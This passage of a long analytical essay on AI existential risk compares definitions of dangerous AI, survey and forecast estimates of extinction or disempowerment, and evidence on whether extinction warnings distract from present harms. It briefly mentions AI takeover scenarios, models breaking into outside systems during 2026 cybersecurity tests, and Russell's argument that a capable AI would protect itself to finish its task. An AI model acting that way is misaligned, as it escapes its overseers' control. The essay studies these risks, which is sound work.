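Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that have all three properties themselves, but people can supply the planning and the strategic awareness. Suppose an intelligence agency owns an AI that is better than any human at hacking and propaganda but doesn't set its own goals. Officials decide what to attack, when to hide and how to respond if somebody notices. If they used the AI to take permanent control of the world, everyone else would be as powerless as after a takeover by an APS system. People also did the planning for Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and spent years choosing the target and working out how to reach it.

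The officials and their AI together have everything Carlsmith requires, so this moves the agency without removing it. He also presents power-seeking by AI as only one worry among several. But where the agency lies makes a large practical difference. Alignment research would do little to stop the officials, but they have to communicate with one another, which leaves evidence for investigators. Police can also arrest them, and each of them can direct only so many systems at once.

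If AI learned to carry out difficult tasks long before it learned to plan, catastrophes directed by people would become possible before catastrophes directed by AI. This argument for concentrating on misuse was stronger when chatbots could barely plan. Now that agents can work for days, both kinds of catastrophe could become possible at around the same time.

AI could help a terrorist make a virus, guide drones in a massacre or hunt submarines, the use that worried Geist, without understanding anything in Searle's sense or having anything like general intelligence. Some of the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe require far more capable AI, because it would have to replace a company's research staff or much of an army. But a robot soldier could help overthrow a government without being able to understand a film or prove a theorem.

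### Naming the hazard instead

Benthall complained that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard. In September 2026 Newport proposed the much more specific "long-horizon, dangerously equipped unsupervised LLM-powered agents". An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Newport describes the agent as an ordinary computer program, built around an LLM, that runs in a loop. The program gives the model the goal and the current situation, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, and repeats.

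Millions of programmers use such agents safely, and Newport cites OpenAI's check of tens of millions of coding agent records, which found no high-severity incidents. He thinks an agent becomes hazardous when it has hacking tools, when its developers have removed the model's guardrails, when few or no checks limit what the program will carry out, and when it runs unsupervised for long periods, sometimes days. He wants companies to stop making this kind of system more powerful. He doesn't believe agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he writes that "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm".

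An inspector could check every item on Newport's list without knowing whether the model understands anything or counts as AGI, which is a great advantage over most definitions. His description also fits the break-ins during cybersecurity tests fairly well. But he is wrong to say that Hubinger was "really referring to" this, since Hubinger's warning was about superintelligence.

The list would also miss some serious dangers. A model that answered a terrorist's questions about viruses, one at a time, would not be a long-running agent. A dictator's surveillance system might operate under constant supervision, and companies could replace their workers with AI that passed every safety check. Newport's claim that Anthropic and OpenAI could abandon these agents and lose almost none of their projected revenue is also doubtful. Customers are paying for assistants that keep working by themselves, and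 a company that improves this ability for harmless tasks will probably improve it for hacking too.

Milton Mueller, who teaches public policy at Georgia Tech, would drop the idea of AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) he calls it an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". He blames the fear of AGI on three mistakes: thinking that a machine's intelligence can be completely general, attributing human motives such as self-preservation to it, and assuming that superior intelligence would bring unlimited physical power.

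Mueller's point about physical power is the strongest, since an AI would need factories, energy and weapons as well as ideas. The point about motives overlooks Russell's argument that a capable system would protect itself in order to finish its task, without any human-like wish to live. If general intelligence is an illusion, that is a problem for laws and forecasts that refer to AGI, but not for arguments that don't use the concept, such as Carlsmith's and warnings about AI-designed viruses or obedient robot armies.

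Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* also argues that AGI is an ill-defined goal that distracts people from better-defined ones. It cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% of the experts preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. The result shows what those experts wanted their field to work on, but someone could give that answer either because they thought AGI was a myth or because they thought it was possible and dangerous.

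### 2047 or 2116

The survey by Grace and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that the choice of definition affects people's expectations. They asked some researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to outperform human workers, at lower cost, in every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. Both questions concerned feasibility rather than adoption and excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

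The forecast date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply was 24 years after the survey, and the date for every occupation was 93 years after it. The 69-year gap is surprising because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't peculiar to this one.

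Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to make forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job may have made full automation harder to imagine.

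The definition may not explain the whole gap. Even when the definition of the milestone stayed the same, answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. People who gave the probability for particular years put the 50% date for AI that can do every task 34 years away, while those who gave the year for particular probabilities put it 17 years away. Wording also affected answers to the survey's questions about extinction. A forecast for "human-level AI" is therefore hard to interpret without the exact question.

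Both forecasts are now more than three years old. People close to the industry have predicted much earlier dates, though they define the technology differently. ControlAI quotes Amodei's prediction of "a 'country of geniuses in a datacenter'", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. It also quotes Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario, in which companies build AI at the level of human experts early in 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and chose these quotations, so they aren't good evidence of how far the average researcher's view has moved since 2023. Amodei's prediction also doesn't require machines that can do physical work such as wiring a house, which both of the survey's definitions do.

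Part of the 2023 survey's forecast is already out of date. It gave AI a less than even chance of doing a few of its 39 tasks within ten years, and one of those few was solving a Millennium Prize problem, a mathematical question that carries a million-dollar reward. About three years later, in November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems. The proof is little evidence about another of those few tasks, installing the wiring in a house. Anyone who reserves the word "genuine" for AI that can do every human job can still say that nobody has built it, but that definition excludes the models that broke into outside systems in 2026.

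## Whether the wording changes probability estimates

In the survey behind the 2047 and 2116 forecasts, Grace and colleagues also asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause disaster. Each researcher received one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. The basic version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added a time limit of 100 years.

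In a separate question, everyone was also asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad". Human extinction was the example given of an extremely bad outcome.

| Outcome | People who answered | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
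| The same, caused by inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming AI that can do every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The 10% median is odd because the loss-of-control version can't describe a more probable event than the basic one. If people's inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI has caused extinction. Different people answered each version, so no individual was being inconsistent. The result is partly explained by people's preference for round numbers. When many of them answer either 5% or 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half answer 10% or above. Here a difference of four percentage points in that share doubled the median.

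With samples of this size, a four-point difference could well be chance. But the loss-of-control version also had a median of 10% in 2022, against 5% for the basic version, with about 150 people answering each. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. Psychologists have found that people sometimes judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. The 100-year limit lowered the share who gave at least 10% from 47% to 41%, as one would expect.

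The format of the question about extremely bad outcomes may have mattered more. The mean answer was 9%, compared with 16% for the basic version. It should have been higher, because the question assumed very capable AI and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment. People may have given the worst outcome less probability because they also had to assign some to good outcomes. Or some may have counted a comfortable kind of disempowerment as "on balance bad".

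None of the four questions measures how likely researchers think extinction is. Greenblatt guesses that one in four AI takeovers would kill everyone. If that is right, a 5% risk of takeover includes a 1.25% risk of extinction by that route.

AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it chose the joined wording because it was interested in anything that would effectively be the end of humanity. It concedes that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can be misleading. It sees some evidence that extinction makes up only a small part of the total, since some respondents wrote in comments that they had other outcomes in mind.

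### Criticism of the 2023 survey

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the survey all made some version of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That claim leaves out half of the question. It also hides how much the researchers disagreed, because 5% was only the median answer. Among those who answered the basic version of the question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, AI Impacts reports that the share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9% between 2016 and 2022, while the median stayed at 5%.

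Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American that many questions were asked from the point of view of people who already believe in existential risk, and that some required researchers to assume that human-level machines would be built. The question about extremely bad outcomes does require that assumption, but the other three don't. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Benthall made the same complaint about the September warnings, and only the loss-of-control version addresses it even slightly.

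Other critics pointed to the survey's funding and sampling. AI Impacts has received money from organizations connected with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, noted that the survey left out authors from the main AI ethics conferences. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction from AI, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assumed.

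AI Impacts gives a fuller defense of its sampling. It wrote to about 20,000 authors, offered to pay them, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% answered, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The best evidence against a biased sample is that researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and worry about AI risk is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey. This doesn't establish what the 85% who didn't answer think. But AI Impacts assigned the three versions at random, so a biased sample would not explain the differences in answers among them.

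### Forecasts of extinction alone

The largest study with a separate question about extinction was a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, tried to persuade each other. The organizers defined extinction as the death of all humans or a fall in world population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

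The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Both groups answered the same question, so the eightfold gap reflects differences between the groups, not the wording. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader noted that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another pointed out that about half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the most open to unusual ideas. The superforecasters may have had the opposite bias. One participant found that many of them suspected recent AI progress was the same sort of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and the forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

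Estimates also varied widely with the choice of outcome. The same superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%, more than five times as high. Several teams thought it would be extremely hard to kill the last few thousand people. They noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in tribes with no outside contact, and doubted that an AI would bother to hunt them down. Someone persuaded by this would give a low probability of extinction even if they thought AI would probably take over the world. The tournament had no question about permanent disempowerment, so nobody knows what probability the superforecasters would have given it.

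Superforecasters' answers also depended on what they assumed. In a questionnaire after the tournament, they put extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% if somebody built artificial general intelligence by 2070. Without that assumption, their median had been 0.225%. Extending the date to 2200 raised the figure to 3%.

The AI experts' median estimate of 3% is close to the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. The two results can't show whether adding disempowerment to the question made a difference, because the 95% confidence interval for the experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%.

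### Percentages and odds

Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect when they surveyed the public. People who answered in percentages gave a median extinction risk of 5%. Another group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

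The experiment changed both the form of the answer and the examples, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which caused the difference in estimates. One thought that people associate percentages with ordinary events such as elections, and odds with remote ones such as winning the lottery. Another suspected the examples and proposed a test that would swap them. One group would see very unlikely events expressed as percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and the other would see everyday events expressed as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. If the examples caused the effect, the group answering in percentages should give the lower estimates.

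If AI researchers are as easily swayed as the public, the 5% median means very little. AI Impacts doubts that they are. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who have thought a great deal about the subject also give answers similar to, or slightly higher than, those of researchers who haven't. If 5% were a careless way of saying "almost none", further thought should lower it. This second argument is weaker, because people who are already worried probably think about the subject more. An employee of the institute also expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected than the public, but a commenter replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would change an estimate by a factor of 750.

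### Asking about lost value

Some surveys of AI safety researchers have used the broad definition of existential catastrophe. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports the results of an August 2020 survey sent to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. The survey used Bostrom's 2013 definition and counted any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. The median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe was 10% and the mean was 23%.

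In May 2021 a MIRI employee asked roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely the value of the future was to be "drastically less than it could have been", and 44 answered. The median estimate was 20% for a loss caused by too little technical safety research, and 30% for one caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

The 2021 figures are higher even though the 2020 question covered more causes, including deliberate misuse. The two surveys had partly different respondents. Among those who gave an affiliation, 19% of the 2021 group worked at MIRI, compared with 2% of the 2020 group, and the MIRI staff gave much higher estimates than anyone else. In 2021 people could also write any number, while in 2020 they chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal.

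"Drastically less" was also vague. The MIRI employee thought that losing 10% of the galaxies humanity could reach would qualify, while Ord reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for cases where very little potential remains. One respondent wasn't sure whether to count a wonderful future that could have been far better, and gave an estimate in between. Each respondent had to choose their own threshold, which is α in Greaves's formula.

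### When the outcome and the date both change

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked the same people several questions. In spring 2023 they recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of discussion, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the skeptics.

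Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years: human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The worried group gave a median of 40% and the skeptics 30%, a ratio of 4 to 3, compared with more than 160 to 1 on the earlier question.

Much of this change came from the longer period. The skeptics didn't expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the worried group expected it by 2045. But the set of outcomes also changed, so the study can't show how much of the new agreement came from the definition. The organizers had also chosen people who disagreed about the first question, so the groups were bound to look far apart on it.

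The study's definition of "existential catastrophe" was narrower than the term suggests. It covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", which meant a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. A rich world permanently ruled by a dictatorship or by AI would not have counted. The wider question could have included such a world, but only if AI had made its people miserable. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the study's definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

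### Estimates from 2026

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its *FAQ*. More recent estimates come from smaller or less typical groups. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Answers from the 59 attendees who agreed to share them had a median of 25% and ranged from 5% to 95%.

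That is five times the AI researchers' median for a fairly similar question. The summit's question didn't require the disempowerment to be "severe", which may have raised the answers a little. The main reason for the gap is probably that people who consider a risk negligible seldom work on it for a living. Attendees' comments show that they also read the question in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future.

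The audience at a book talk gave even higher figures. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event in March, where Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Kestin put counterarguments to him. They asked the basic 2023 question but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%.

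The mean estimate rose from 50.5% before Soares spoke to 56.9% afterward, but the question stayed the same, so its wording can't explain the rise. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Most of the gap between the audience's mean and the AI researchers' mean of 16% existed before the talk. Kestin and Soares name several possible causes of that gap: the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, AI had advanced since 2023, the new assumption may have raised estimates, and people had to pick one of seven ranges, five of which were above 20%.

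Assumptions like this one also make public statements hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two estimates from AI researchers that are far above Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought such measures had a 50% chance of being adopted and would eliminate the risk, his overall estimate would be 35%.

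A much lower threshold produces high estimates from a wider range of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as "catastrophic harm". The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing harm on that scale within five years if current trends continue. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, whereas the 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than one person in ten. The experts' estimates are compatible with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

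### The same question put to language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk asked 241 language models the basic 2023 question, word for word. The median answer was 10%, twice the researchers' median, and the middle 90% of the models' estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk doesn't regard these as independent judgments. The models' training data probably included published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models tended to give higher figures, but price is only a rough guide to ability.

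Kauk also had each model choose the most likely main cause from four options. Loss of control over AI, which he labeled "rogue AI", accounted for 88% of answers, and competition between companies or countries for 10%. Malicious use accounted for almost none. That category included AI-assisted bioterrorism and the use of AI for propaganda, censorship and surveillance.

This result should not reassure anyone worried about dictators, because the question asked about disempowerment "of the human species", which suggests that AI, rather than other people, would take the power. A model or a person answering it might therefore leave out a world in which a few people rule everyone else forever. Kauk used only one wording, so can't show whether another would have changed the answers. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gives some reason to suspect that it would. In that survey, 73% of the researchers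 asked said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, though they weren't asked whether such control could become permanent.

### An experiment on the wording

Respondents differ widely even when they answer the same question. Superforecasters and AI experts do, and so do different groups of AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, many of them from a single fellowship program, but the gap is too wide for the small sample alone to explain.

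There is less evidence about how the definition of existential catastrophe affects estimates. The superforecasters' answers show that people distinguish between extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity. Grace and colleagues randomly varied the cause and the time limit, but every version of their question combined extinction with disempowerment. None of these studies randomly assigned people to a question about extinction alone or one that also included permanent disempowerment.

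An experiment could test whether wording changes estimates among the population of AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Each researcher would estimate the probability of one of four outcomes, assigned at random: every human dies, people survive but permanently lose control to AI, either of these happens, or the future loses most of its value in any way. All four versions would specify AI as the cause and 2100 as the deadline, make the same assumptions about AI progress, and ask for a percentage. If 2,800 people replied, as in 2023, each group would have about 700 members, enough to detect a difference between groups of roughly eight percentage points in the share who answer at least 10%.

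Suppose the people asked about extinction gave the same probabilities as those asked about extinction or loss of control. They might believe that nearly every loss of control would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. Or they might have a single number in mind for "AI disaster" and give it however the question is worded. The researchers could find out by asking everyone to divide 100% among extinction, permanent loss of control with survivors, and neither. People with the first view would give almost no probability to loss of control with survivors, while people with a single number in mind might split it between the two disasters.

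The organizers could run the same experiment with superforecasters and with people who work on AI safety. Comparing the two groups' answers to the same version would show how much estimates depend on who is asked, while comparing versions within a group would show the effect of the wording. A fifth version could ask about permanent rule by a few people who control AI. If its median were as high as the median for loss of control to AI, surveys that ask only about extinction and the disempowerment of the human species could be missing a large part of what researchers fear.

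## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from other harms

Critics such as O'Sullivan think that warnings about extinction distract people from job losses, biased software and surveillance. A reader, for example, might worry less about her job after an article saying that AI could kill everyone, and an editor might drop a story about hiring software to make room for that article. A legislature debating extinction might run out of time for a privacy bill, and a foundation might move its grants to research on extinction. Most of the evidence is about readers, and it doesn't settle whether editors, legislators and foundations are distracted too.

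### Three experiments on readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, one group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

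Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they said how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table gives the average change in ratings among people who had read about existential threats. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many tests they ran.

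| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

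Headlines about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their ratings of immediate harms mostly stayed about the same or rose slightly. Even after reading these headlines, people considered immediate harms more likely than an existential catastrophe.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, when people rated how significant the impact of immediate harms would be. After the correction, its P value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The third experiment repeated the question and found no fall. Its P value implies a margin of error from about −0.18 to +0.40, which is evidence against a drop as large as 0.42 but not against a small one. The two results average to a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even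 if it were real. But half of the people in the second experiment were British and nobody in the third was, so a larger effect in Britain is still possible.

The article's title therefore slightly overstates its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" drawing attention from present problems, which is a fair description of the results.

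The ratings also leave out much of what worries the critics. A person can rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, but a newspaper has limited space, and when an editor replaces a story about biased software with one about extinction, readers lose the first story. Measuring that loss would require comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms, rather than with people who read nothing. Reading five headlines once may also not have the same effect as reading months of news.

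*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open how talk of extinction affects public agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

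### Laws, searches and grants in 2023

In 2023, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Hinton's departure from Google and the Center for AI Safety's statement all came within about ten weeks. The policies that followed offer some evidence about whether talk of extinction crowds out other subjects in institutions. If it does, we would expect those policies to neglect present harms.

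Talk of extinction did not draw attention from other harms in the United States. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, complained that month that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on workers' rights, privacy, deepfakes and election interference, though introducing a bill takes much less of a legislature's time than passing one.

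Britain provides better evidence for the critics. At the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing international talks and each country's own laws were better suited to present harms. This division is reasonable only if those other processes get enough attention. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

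Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright were more common after the spring warnings than in the months before, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons were less common. These changes could have had other causes, because interest in AI of every kind was growing. After allowing for that growth, more searching about existential risk was associated with somewhat less searching about copyright and somewhat more about the Algorithmic Justice League. For most other subjects, including autonomous weapons, there was no clear effect in either direction.

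Groups that work on present harms did not lose their funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so they may have begun considering some of these grants before the warnings about extinction. Nobody knows whether the groups would have received even more if the public had heard less about extinction.

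The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a critic of exaggerated claims about AI, has since said that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks events have not supported it, either for individuals or for the coalitions that lobby governments. In his view, people who work on AI safety and those who work on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since the 2023 order, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

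### Which warnings people say they would act on

Warnings about extinction can displace other political demands only if people act on them, and before September 2026 few people seemed likely to do so. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction likely and left AI off their list, so only about 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, barely more than the 5% or 6% of everyone else.

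Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least persuasive. This method forced people to choose between messages, unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

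Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, even though such weapons are one way AI might cause extinction. People may respond better to a danger they can picture, which would support Benthall's complaint that warnings of extinction leave out how it would happen.

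The test used only three messages for each theme, so one badly chosen sentence can change the result. This happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt "what's even real anymore" pulled down the average. The test also measured what people said would persuade them, not what they did. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

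Trippenbach and colleagues aren't neutral. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public over AI, and their coauthors are from Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. But they have no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail, since they take the danger seriously and say that early warnings about it moved them to act. They hope that campaigns about jobs and children will produce safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they admit that governments might go no further than age limits for chatbots.

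If Trippenbach and colleagues are right that few people respond to talk of extinction, its harm differs from the one critics usually describe. It would draw little attention away from workers, but campaigners would waste money and public appearances on an argument that persuades almost nobody. Trippenbach and colleagues also point to Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the warnings of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, after news reports connected a teenager's suicide with a chatbot.

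### After September 2026

The response to Coxon's resignation is evidence that extinction can hold the public's attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". If worry about extinction reduces people's other worries, those worries should have weakened that month.

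There is little sign that talk of extinction has drawn attention from other harms. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. This is one of the few before-and-after comparisons from the same pollster, although "harm" in daily life could mean anything from losing a job to receiving bad advice.

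*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from the last week of September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) includes an interview with a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry, nearly three weeks after the warnings, was still losing his job to self-driving trucks.

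The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities had already risen from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). No later poll repeated that question in a way that would show whether the rise continued after September, but the public ranks workers as high as human control, so it is still concerned about them.

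The warnings don't seem to have changed views on the pace of AI much either. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the figure at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) at 71% in May. The three pollsters offered different answer choices, so the small differences mean little.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If worrying about extinction made people care less about jobs, Democrats should now care less about workers than Republicans do, but Labow reports that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to protect workers. This test is weak, because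 Democrats might have become even more concerned about workers if they had heard less about extinction.

Surveillance and military use are harder to judge. In March, YouGov found that 76% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on government surveillance, compared with 41% who were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Another YouGov poll that month (2026) found more support than opposition for limits on the military's use of AI. Pollsters would have to ask the same questions again to know whether either concern rose or fell.

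In politics, concern about present harms may have helped the warning about extinction. Lichtenberg notes that public opinion had turned against data centers in February and March 2026, largely before Coxon resigned. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of people were worried about higher electricity rates. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Hinton had no such backlash to build on in 2023. Lichtenberg also suggests another explanation, an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Both explanations could be true. Data centers remained a political issue afterwards, and Ortutay and Sanders describe them as prominent in major races before the November elections.

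People also supported strong laws before Coxon's resignation had much effect. Common Dreams reported a poll in which 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. The results appeared one day after Coxon resigned, so most respondents had probably answered before they heard of him.

### What remains untested

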